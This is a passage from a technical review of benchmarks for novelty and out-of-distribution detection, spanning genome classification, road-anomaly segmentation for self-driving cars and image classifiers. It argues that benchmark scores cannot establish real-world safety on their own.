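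Splitting classes by discovery date gives researchers less say over which ones count as new, and it comes closest to the situation of a developer who must release a classifier before the next discovery. The bacterial benchmark only partly reproduces that situation. Ren and colleagues dated each genus by its earliest genome in the catalogue, which can be long after its discovery. Microbiologists named *Faecalibacterium*, a common gut bacterium, in 2002, yet it is among the test genera dated 2016 or later. The benchmark's ten familiar genera are also a small selection of those already known in 2011. A classifier trained on all of them would have more genera to confuse with a new one, but it might also learn features that distinguish bacteria better.

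The newer *PBsim Taxanomic Classification ID/OOD benchmark dataset* (2026) varies the degree of novelty instead. It draws on 4,634 genomes, one for each genus, and sorts groups of organisms by how well the training data represent them. Its simulated sequences are about 6,000 letters long. Researchers can use the dataset to measure how a detector's miss rate changes as organisms become less familiar, which is more informative than a single average over 60 genera.

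Even a perfect split by date can include only organisms that someone has since found, sequenced and named. Ren and colleagues also chose the most common genera, with the most data. Bai and colleagues cite estimates that 85% to 99% of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) will not grow in a laboratory, so they are harder to study and take longer to catalogue. Detectors may catch more of the missing organisms than the benchmarks suggest if most are distant relatives of known ones, but fewer if many are close relatives. No labelled test set can show which is true.

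## Experiments with unfamiliar objects and scenes on the road

A DNA sequence or a tissue slide can get a single novelty score, but a street photograph needs a score for every pixel because the car has to locate the unfamiliar object, such as a kangaroo on an otherwise ordinary road. Many driving systems use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. Researchers often train these networks on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs labelled with 19 classes. A pixel-level detector adds a novelty score for each pixel, and the pixels that pass a threshold should form the shape of the unknown object.

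### Why pixels are harder than whole images

A pixel's class depends on its surroundings as well as its own colour. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network using only context might mistake a large animal in the middle of the road for a vehicle, while one using only local appearance might mistake the people on a billboard for real ones. The paper's detector compares predictions made with different amounts of context, which tend to match on known objects and differ on novel ones. It gave a clearer warning about an oversized telephone that the original network had confidently labelled a car. But the predictions also differed on an ordinary street sign, causing a false alarm.

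Object boundaries cause false alarms too. The network's confidence drops where a car meets the road behind it, because pixels there are hard to assign to one class. A detector based on confidence therefore tends to flag the outlines of familiar objects.

Distant objects are hard to detect because they cover so few pixels. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) reports that unknown objects fill only 0.11% of the image on average in the Lost and Found test set. On these images, a detector that caught every unknown pixel but also wrongly flagged 1% of familiar pixels would flag about nine familiar pixels for every unknown one.

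AUROC hides this problem, so researchers also report average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and average precision is its average as the threshold falls and the detector catches more unknown pixels. A perfect detector scores 100%, while random guessing scores roughly the share of pixels that are unknown, which here is 0.11%.

### How researchers made the test sets

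Lost and Found, from 2016, was the first public test set of this kind for driving. It contains real photographs of small hazards staged on roads. The photographs look natural but come from one city and show only 35 different objects. Developers may train on all but nine of these objects.

Fishyscapes includes a selection of those photographs and a second part, called Static, which consists of Cityscapes scenes with cut-out objects pasted in. Pasting is an easy way to add variety, but the light on a pasted object often comes from the wrong direction, so a detector can respond to the pasting instead of the object. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, left Static out of their comparison of detectors because developers who use outlier exposure often paste objects into their training images in the same way.

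Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards to remove such clues. They placed 250 three-dimensional models, including kangaroos, pirate ships and grandfather clocks, in a driving simulator, which computed the lighting. The training images came from three simulated towns and the 1,500 test images from two others. The team acknowledges that the objects' sizes and positions may be unrealistic. A detector that works in a simulator also may not work on images from a real camera.

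For BDD-Anomaly, the same team used real photographs and treated motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown. They removed every image containing any of these objects from the training data and tested on 810 images that contained them. The objects appear at natural sizes and positions, but no developer would leave bicycles out of a real car's training data. The test also depends heavily on bicycles, because the source collection has 10,229 of them and only 180 trains.

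SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark from 2021, has an anomaly track with 100 test photographs collected from the web and an obstacle track with 327 photographs of objects on roads, some taken at night or in snow. The organisers keep the correct answers secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a detector to the test. But the obstacle track has only 31 different objects, and it counts errors only on the road, so false alarms in the trees don't affect the score.

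In the dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) criticises most of these test sets as too simple. Many pictures show one strange object on an otherwise empty road, so a detector could score well by treating anything on the road as an anomaly. Some supposedly unknown objects, such as dogs, may also appear without labels in the training photographs.

### From the maximum logit to current scores

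Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a very simple score, the largest logit, worked better than maximum softmax probability. They did not convert the logits into probabilities, and they treated a low value as a sign of novelty.

Suppose a network with the classes car, truck and road receives an image of a van and produces logits of 9, 9 and 0. Softmax splits the probability between car and truck, so the maximum is only 0.50. An unknown object with logits of 3, 1 and 0 gets a maximum probability of 0.84. A detector using the maximum probability would therefore rate the van as more novel than the unknown object. A detector using the largest logit would rank them correctly. Using the largest logit may also reduce false alarms at boundaries between classes, because one class's logit can rise as the other's falls, which keeps the maximum high.

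| Test set | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | Maximum softmax probability | 0.877 | 33.7% | 6.6% |
| StreetHazards | Maximum logit | 0.893 | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Maximum softmax probability | 0.877 | 24.5% | 3.7% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Maximum logit | 0.926 | 14.0% | 5.4% |

An FPR95 of 14% means flagging about 128,000 familiar pixels in each BDD-Anomaly image, even with a high AUROC of 0.926. Unknown objects cover about 7,600 pixels in an average image. The team also tried reconstructing the picture, as Pomerleau had done, but the average precision was only 2.2% on StreetHazards and 0.7% on BDD-Anomaly.

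Scores have risen a great deal since then. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, maximum softmax probability has an average precision of 15.7% and an FPR95 of 16.6%. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their own detector with other recent ones, and these are among the best results:

| Test set | Detector | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
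| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| Fishyscapes, Static | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |

No detector is best on every benchmark. PixOOD is the best on Lost and Found but has an FPR95 of 54% on the anomaly track, while LARAD's FPR95 rises to 11.6% on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this rise to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

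Outlier exposure accounts for some of the progress. The detector RbA ("Rejected by All") flags pixels that fit none of the known classes. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, its FPR95 on the obstacle track is 0.08% with outlier exposure and 3.33% without it. They warn that this gain may not carry over to objects unlike those used in training.

Scores are much lower for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) added camera images to a lidar detector and tested it on Spotting the Unexpected, a recent set of real road scenes. Average precision rose from 27.5% to 35.7%. FPR95, the share of normal points wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous ones, fell from 34.9% to 10.6%. At that threshold, the detector still flagged 20.55 million points across the validation data.

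### Missed objects and false alarms

Pixel scores give large objects more weight than small ones. A detector that outlines an overturned lorry perfectly and misses a loose wheel gets almost full marks. Shoeb and colleagues therefore also report a score called F1, which counts whole objects:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

An object counts as found if the detector's outline overlaps it enough, and the final score is an average over several overlap thresholds.

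On the obstacle track, RbA has an average precision of 95.1% but an F1 of only 57.4%. If it raised as many false alarms as it missed obstacles, it would find about 223 of the 388 obstacles and miss 165. Some of those misses would be objects it detected but outlined badly. LR has the best F1, 78.4%, which on the same assumption means missing 84 obstacles. LR also has the best F1 on a version of Lost and Found, at 72.6%, but its FPR95 there is 100%, because it gives some unknown pixels such low novelty scores that catching 95% of them would mean flagging the entire road.

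Average precision can also improve while false alarms increase. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares a new detector with an earlier one, Mask2Anomaly, on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. Average precision rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, but the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.4%. For a car that brakes at every alarm, the older detector might be better at that level of recall.

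The location of a false alarm also matters, because a planner can ignore one in the sky but not one in its own lane. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* that existing detectors often gave high novelty scores to sky and trees. LARAD's published failures include false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains.

A detector also has to be fast. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels about 2 metres. An older method, S2M, takes 0.28 seconds on different hardware, during which the car would travel about 8 metres.

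Bogdoll tested RbA and a lidar detector called REAL in more complex simulated traffic, with 178 kinds of unusual object. RbA had an AUROC of 0.57 and REAL had 0.43, and both had an FPR95 of 100%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Bogdoll scored half-metre cubes of space instead of pixels, which made unknown objects an even smaller share of the total. Neither detector had outlier exposure, but its absence alone is unlikely to explain RbA's failure, since RbA still reaches an average precision of 87.9% on the obstacle track without it.

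### Rare cases from recorded driving

Researchers can find unfamiliar objects and scenes in recordings of ordinary driving, without having to stage or simulate them. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched such recordings for objects that were both risky and novel. They counted an object as risky if it blocked the car's path or was about to, and as novel if it belonged to no common class or was an unusual example of one.

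The dataset's largest source was ONCE, a collection of about a million scenes from Chinese cities. Software used lidar to find objects standing above the road surface, then discarded background such as buildings and anything that an existing object detector recognised as a common road user. This left about 10% of the scenes for people to check, and they kept 1,057. With scenes from Germany and Singapore added, the full dataset has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects, most of them traffic cones or barriers.

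Li and colleagues then tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. No standard detector exceeded an average recall of 12.8%. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several standards for how well the box fits. The team reports a drop of 30% to 50% from results on ordinary driving datasets.

Much of that drop was predictable, because more than 90% of the objects belong to classes the standard detectors had never learned to find. The search also kept objects that one detector had failed to recognise, so the set over-represents cases that are hard for similar detectors. More worryingly, the detectors often missed unusual examples of classes they had learned, such as cyclists. A detector designed to find objects of unseen classes did somewhat better, but was still unreliable. If a car scores novelty only for objects it has already found, it cannot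 raise an alarm about the ones it misses. Pixel-level detectors avoid this problem by scoring the whole image.

Waymo's researchers published *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 4,021 clips of rare situations, each 20 seconds long. It is for testing end-to-end models, which here output a path for the car. They used rules to find events such as a cyclist losing control, a uniformed person directing traffic, or an animal on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, the rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

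The result is the 0.03% of driving that Waymo calls the long tail, or about one mile in 3,000. Such driving is far more common than the surprises in Koopman's example, which occur once in a million miles. The rules also rely on labels that Waymo's software produces automatically, so they could miss an event that the software labeled incorrectly. To widen the search, the team added some scenes by hand and used a language model to find unusual objects.

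The test measures how well a model responds, without requiring it to raise an alarm. For each clip, human raters choose the moment when the car has to make a decision and score three possible paths from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The test compares the model's path with the rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. At normal speeds, the model gets a rated path's full score at 3 seconds if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of that path. The limits are wider at 5 seconds. Outside the limits, the score falls quickly. For example, if a path is rated 10 and the model is 1.2 metres to the side of it at 3 seconds but within the limits at 5 seconds, the model scores 6.3 and 10, an average of about 8.2.

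No path scores below 4, even if it turns right where every rated path turns left. Poutine, the best model Xu and colleagues describe, averaged 7.99 after training with this score as its reward. A model that scored 10 on two thirds of the clips and 4 on the rest would average 8, so the average alone cannot show how often a model chooses a dangerous path. Xu and colleagues still prefer their score to the usual measure, distance from the path the car took, because several paths may be safe. Across 19 submissions, the two measures were only mildly related.

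Even collections of rare events contain mostly moderately difficult ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes 20,000 clips that an automatic system scored for difficulty and people then checked. About 81% scored 5 or 6 out of 10, meaning that the car had to adjust its driving but was not close to a collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10. Roadworks make up a large share of the collection.

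### Unknown objects and unusual situations

A scene can be dangerous and unusual even if the model labels every pixel correctly, as with Koopman's construction worker holding up a stop sign. Bogdoll uses a classification that separates such cases from unknown objects. An unknown object, such as a vending machine in the road, is an object-level anomaly. A scene-level anomaly is a known object in an unusual place or in unusual numbers, such as a traffic sign lying in the lane or a crowd of runners. A scenario-level anomaly takes time to unfold, as when a pedestrian suddenly runs in front of the car, so a single photograph may not reveal it. Bogdoll produced simulated examples of each, but the main test sets cover them unevenly:

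| Test set | Unknown objects | Known objects in unusual places or numbers | Unusual events | The model's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards, Fishyscapes, Lost and Found, SegmentMeIfYouCan | Yes | Few, if any | No | Mark the pixels |
| BDD-Anomaly | Ordinary classes withheld from training | No | No | Mark the pixels |
| CODA | Yes | Some | No | Draw a box around each object |
| Bogdoll's large simulated set | Yes | No | Sudden braking only | Mark the object |
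| Waymo's long-tail set | Some | Yes | Yes | Choose a path |

Mu and colleagues designed LARAD to detect familiar objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone is harmless beside the road but hazardous in the lane, and a detector that looks for unfamiliar textures may ignore it in both places. The team cut objects out of the background of Cityscapes photographs, pasted them onto roads in photographs from the same collection, and removed implausible results by hand. Adding more than 6,000 of these images to the training data raised average precision on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, from 92.1% to 94.1%. The team did not report a separate score for misplaced familiar objects, so it is unknown how much detection of those improved.

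Detecting unusual events requires a model of how scenes normally change. Bogdoll adapted a novelty detector from work on surveillance video. It predicts the next image and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. An object detector draws boxes around the objects it recognises, and every pixel outside them gets a novelty score of zero. Bogdoll tested the method on a vehicle ahead that braked much harder than any in the training data. At a threshold that caught 95% of the braking vehicle's pixels inside the boxes, the method wrongly flagged 2.6% of familiar pixels. This rate is low partly because of the zero scores outside the boxes. The reliance on boxes also means that the method could notice a familiar car braking strangely but would miss a kangaroo that the object detector had failed to find.

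## What benchmark scores can and cannot establish

The detector RbA has an average precision of 95.1% on one set of road photographs, but it did little better than guessing in Bogdoll's simulated traffic. Both results can be correct because the tests differ. Since about 2020, several groups have studied the tests themselves, mostly with image classifiers, for which large public datasets exist and anyone can rerun a detector.

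### Telling datasets apart

Most tests follow Hendrycks and Gimpel in taking novel inputs from a second dataset. Ahmed and Courville (2020) objected in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that two datasets usually differ in much more than the objects they show. Collecting, cropping and compressing the images leaves quirks in each dataset, and a detector can score well by recognising those quirks.

One detector, built to show how easy this is, models only the colour values of individual pixels and has no information about shapes. Its familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

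| Source of the novel images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects), cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class withheld from training, average over the ten classes | 11.2% |

The tests in the first five rows were standard at the time. In the last row, the novel images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, and the pixel detector does about as well as guessing. Guessing scores 10% if one test image in ten belongs to the withheld class.

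Maximum softmax probability from a real classifier did better on the withheld classes, but its average precision was only 34.9%. Scores ranged from 49.1% for deer to 14.1% for cars, which were perhaps harder to detect because trucks remained in the training set. Finer distinctions were harder, as when classifiers learned five of six kinds of spider and average precision for the missing kind was 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

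More accurate classifiers were not always better at detecting novel inputs. Blanking out a random patch of each training image raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% but did not improve average precision, which was 34.4%. Training the network to predict each image's rotation as well as its class raised accuracy to 96.8% and average precision to 40.2%.

### Familiar objects in "novel" test sets

ImageNet's thousand categories cover much of what people photograph, so pictures that contain none of them are hard to find. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly use as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers, leaving unclear cases out of the count.

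| Test set | Images that show a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other categories are new but include images of ImageNet classes, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

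These mistakes lower the scores of good models. One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, a fairly recent type of network, recognised the pole with high confidence, and the test counted this as a missed novelty. An older network recognised nothing, and the test counted its low confidence as a successful detection. In Species, 57% of the supposedly novel images show something familiar. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would correctly accept most of these, so it would appear to miss about 54% of the novel images. More than 85% of one strong detector's recorded misses on Species were images of this kind.

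Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, and the quirks that Ahmed and Courville described make them look better, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then assembled NINCO, a clean test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. The detector with the best average, a vision transformer scored by Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which look like ImageNet's sea lions. It also missed 91% of cat-faced spiders and 84% of doughnuts, which networks often classified as bagels. The fur seals can be identified, since a similar network trained on about 21,000 categories labelled 92% of them correctly.

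They also tried images that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With one network, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black image and every white image as familiar, while maximum softmax probability rejected them all. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, the more elaborate methods, each failed several of these simple tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

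### New objects and new styles

A clean set of novel images can still differ from the training images in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove that difference too. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand categories, so that familiar and novel images were collected the same way. They left out any class that contains a familiar class or falls within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the familiar class "ice cream". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the familiar ones, because some pairs, such as violin and viola, look almost identical.

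They also dropped every class of living thing, because the collection's animal categories overlap. The resulting test of new objects is careful, but it has no classes such as kangaroo or fur seal.

Newer detectors lost nearly all of their advantage on this set. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. ASH simplifies a network's internal activity before computing a score.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
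|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |

OpenImage-O is one of the cleaner sets in Bitterwolf and colleagues' survey, so contamination is unlikely to explain the difference. Yang and colleagues attribute it to style, and three further experiments support this explanation. In the first, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. ViM had rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but it rated the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62%.

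The second experiment compared sketches of objects the classifier had learned with photographs of objects it had not. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that it usually scored a sketch of a familiar object as more novel than a photograph of a new one. ViM's AUROC was 0.318. The third experiment used untrained networks with random weights. No image can be familiar to such a network, yet the detectors still tended to flag blurred images. Detector scores therefore depend partly on properties of the image that are unrelated to the training distribution.

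### Rankings that change with the test

Even if a hospital or carmaker allows for inflated scores, the detector that does best on one test may not do best on another. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared methods on 16 pairs of familiar and novel datasets, using the same kind of network and the same training procedure throughout. No method won on every pair. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN, a refinement of maximum softmax probability, on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the team trained on a tenth of the familiar data.

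Two toy datasets show how the ranking of two novelty detectors can reverse. In one, the novel points lie far from both the familiar points and the boundary between the classes. A classifier is very confident there, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while a detector that measures distance to the training data has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the novel points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points. Maximum softmax probability then has an AUROC of 1, and the distance detector has an AUROC of 0.325. Better engineering would not remove these failures, because each detector depends on a different assumption about where novel inputs lie.

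Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *OpenOOD v1.5*, with about 40 methods and four sets of familiar images, and again found no overall winner. Among the methods that work on an already trained ImageNet classifier, ASH was the best at detecting both near and far novelty, but on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than maximum softmax probability. ASH also lost much of its accuracy when the network was a transformer.

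The 2025 medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues includes some of the same detectors. The AUROCs for near novelty, side by side, are:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average of three medical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.532 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| MDSEns | 0.604 | 0.497 | 0.961 |

MDSEns is no better than guessing on ImageNet and almost perfect on the medical images. The networks and novel inputs also differ between the columns, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of this gap. Still, someone choosing a detector for a clinic from the ImageNet column would have rejected the one with the highest medical score. Rejecting it might have been right because MDSEns mainly picks up how an image was made, but its low ImageNet score would have been the wrong reason.

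Zhang and colleagues then added photographs of familiar objects with noise, blur or an unusual style, which a detector was supposed to accept. For most methods, the AUROC on ImageNet's near novelty fell by more than 10 percentage points. For maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A car's camera regularly has to work in rain and glare, so the lower figure is probably more relevant for driving.

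### Catching novelty and catching errors

All these tests reward a detector for spotting novelty. A passenger cares whether the model is wrong, and the two can come apart in both directions:

| Input | Classifier's answer | What a novelty detector should do | What a failure detector should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a frog | Wrong | Accept | Flag |
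| Very over-bright photograph of a cat | Right | Flag | Accept |
| Kangaroo, when the list has only deer | Wrong | Flag | Flag |

Guérin and colleagues used the cats and the frog to show how hard it is to say where novelty begins. Their classifier correctly labeled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they increased the brightness in three steps. Any brightness threshold for calling an image novel is a matter of choice, but each of the classifier's answers can be marked right or wrong without one.

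The researchers also simulated a perfect novelty detector to see how much safety it would provide, which they could do because they knew which test images were novel. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The rest were mistakes on familiar images, which a perfect novelty detector accepts by definition. It caught an even smaller share when the novelty was a change in appearance or a deliberate attack, and it also rejected many correct answers.

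Even the 93% depends on how many novel images the experimenters included. Suppose a classifier gets 8% of familiar images wrong and every novel one wrong. On a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,800 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of them, or 92.6%. If only one input in 100,000 is novel, the same detector catches only about one error in 8,000, because nearly all the errors are on familiar inputs. Many of those errors may be harmless, such as confusing a bus with a lorry, but the benefit of novelty detection still depends heavily on how often novel inputs occur in use, which the test does not measure.

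Guérin and colleagues compared six monitoring methods over 54 combinations of dataset and network, scoring each method once on detecting novel inputs and once on detecting the network's errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the network's internal activity on training images and rejects whatever falls outside, caught the largest share of errors. It showed no such advantage when scored on novelty. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these outliers had stretched the boxes. Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of correct answers.

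Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that four separate research fields were all trying to predict a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and methods of comparison. They also considered it unrealistic to test only on new classes, because a known object whose appearance has changed can also cause a failure. According to Yang and colleagues, this study, the one by Guérin and colleagues, and two others all concluded that recent advances in novelty detection had not improved failure detection.

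Yang and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this. When they counted both new objects and misclassified familiar ones as errors, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.869 on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, compared with 0.841 for maximum logit and 0.825 for ViM. It also came first in all four of their other comparisons.

The earlier van example helps explain the reversal. Maximum logit correctly treats the van as familiar, but the network's label, car or truck, is quite likely to be wrong, and only maximum softmax probability gives a warning. Yang and colleagues found this pattern across the whole test. The two scores ranked the new objects almost identically, and maximum logit did slightly better on novelty because it accepted more of the familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. Accepting more of these errors is worse for a system that has to avoid accidents.

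Even when monitors are judged by how well they catch errors, their rankings vary between studies. Guérin and colleagues found that the benefits of ReAct, which clips unusually high activity inside the network, were clearest when they counted errors. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, ReAct was among the worst at catching errors, with an AUROC of 0.657. A test of failure detection also uses a limited sample of errors, so it too cannot measure how well a monitor catches errors nobody has seen.

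The choice of standard can decide whether a result counts as a failure. Li and colleagues trained a language model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, detectors based on the model's uncertainty also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset, SNLI. The detectors were therefore useless for telling novel pairs from familiar ones. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of its pairs correctly, in which case the detectors were right to accept them.

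Researchers in safety engineering have largely moved towards counting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the inputs came from. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a standard between the two, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its estimates normally rely. This could catch an image that looks ordinary but produces a confident output unsupported by those features. It could also reject an answer that happens to be right, which may be acceptable for a landing aircraft.

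Novelty detection is still useful in its own right when people are looking for new things. A biologist wants to know about an undescribed species even if the classifier's guess would do no harm.

### When novelty is rare

Test sets often contain thousands of novel images, and roads do not. Ahmed and Courville refused to report AUROC for this reason.

Take a detector that catches 95% of novel scenes and flags 5% of familiar ones. The share of its alarms that are genuine depends almost entirely on how common novelty is:

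| Share of scenes that are novel | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.019% |

Suppose the detector in a car scores one scene a second, and one scene in 100,000 is novel. Nearly all of the 3,600 scenes it scores each hour are familiar, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, which produces about 180 false alarms an hour. A novel scene appears about once in 28 hours, and the detector catches 95% of them, so about one alarm in 5,300 is genuine.

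If an error is as bad as 1,000 handovers, as assumed earlier, this detector does more harm than good because it hands over about 5,300 times to prevent at most one error. It would be worth having if an error were as bad as 10,000 handovers.

A tolerable rate might be one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or one in 3.6 million scenes at one scene a second. By the rule of three, showing that a detector achieves this rate takes about 11 million familiar scenes without a false alarm. A car would record that many in roughly 3,000 hours of driving, but the scenes have to be independent, and two pictures of the same street a second apart are nearly the same. If a car has to drive for a minute before its surroundings are effectively new, the test takes about 180,000 hours, or around 20 years of continuous driving by one car. A fleet of 1,000 cars could do it in a little over a week, although cars in one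 city in one week share the same weather and roadworks.

Reaching that rate also requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more novel scenes. If the scores of familiar and novel scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of novel scenes and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.99. When its threshold is raised until it flags only 2.8 in 10 million familiar scenes, it catches about 4% of novel ones. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so the true figure could be much higher or much lower. It depends on the most extreme one in several million familiar scenes, and a test set of 50,000 images contains almost no information about those.

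### What follows from a score

A benchmark score can support three kinds of conclusion.

- It can show that one method is better than another on a stated kind of novelty. The comparison is fair if both methods use the same network and training data and nobody tuned either of them on the test images. The conclusion then has to keep its conditions. "ASH beats maximum softmax probability on ImageNet" is too broad, since ASH loses its lead on ImageNet-OOD.
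- It can expose a failure. This does not require a representative test, because a single clear case is enough. An engineer who learns that a detector accepts black images can add a simple check for a dead camera the same afternoon.
- It can rule out a claim. If a supplier promises that a detector will flag any animal missing from the training data, a 98% miss rate on fur seals refutes the promise, even though fur seals are rare on roads.

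Three other quantities matter more to a safety case, and no score on a fixed test set can supply them.

- The first is the detection rate for kinds of novelty that nobody sampled. The classes in a test set are the ones its makers thought of, and they are not a random draw from what a system will meet. Given the impossibility results described earlier, no cleverer calculation can fill the gap without an assumption about the missing classes.
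- Nor can a score show how often novelty occurs in use. The experimenter decides how many novel images go into the test, so their share there carries no information about the road. That has to come from operating logs, with estimates such as Good-Turing's.
- The harm avoided is the furthest out of reach, because several steps separate an alarm from a prevented injury. Imagine 10,000 novel scenes, of which the detector catches 9,500. Say the model would have been wrong in 30% of those, one error in 100 would have injured someone, and the fallback works half the time. The alarms then prevent about 14 injuries. At 5,300 false alarms for each genuine one, they come with about 50 million needless stops. If one stop in a million injures someone, the detector causes about 50 injuries. All of these figures are invented, and apart from the detection and false-alarm rates, a benchmark measures none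 of them.

### The case for shared tests

People who build benchmarks know most of this, but they can fairly reply that research was worse without shared tests. Zhang and colleagues charted the evaluations in more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had tuned their methods on the final test images. A common platform with separate images for tuning makes such results harder to produce, and it lets others find mistakes. For example, the first version of OpenOOD had some of the same classes in its training outliers and its test images, which turned a test of novelty into ordinary classification. The next version corrected this.

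Criticism has also changed the tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* excludes the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, on which Ahmed and Courville's pixel detector scored over 99%, and it includes NINCO. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which proposes a new detector, describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its datasets. These changes don't fix everything, because the near-novelty score for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5* averages NINCO with SSB-hard, and 41.6% of the SSB-hard images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contained familiar objects.

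Detection methods have also made real progress on these tests. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0.760 on ImageNet's near novelty. Combining ASH with AugMix, a way of training on altered copies of each image, raises it to 0.822. Results on the same platform also made it clear that detection of near novelty was improving more slowly than detection of far novelty, which helps researchers decide what to work on next. These are convincing reasons to use benchmarks in research, but they don't justify putting an AUROC in a carmaker's safety case.

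### What a more informative test would report

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the miss rate for every class instead of only an average. A developer of a car for Australia could then check the miss rate for large animals and ignore the one for doughnuts. The classes with the highest miss rates deserve the most attention, because an average hides them.

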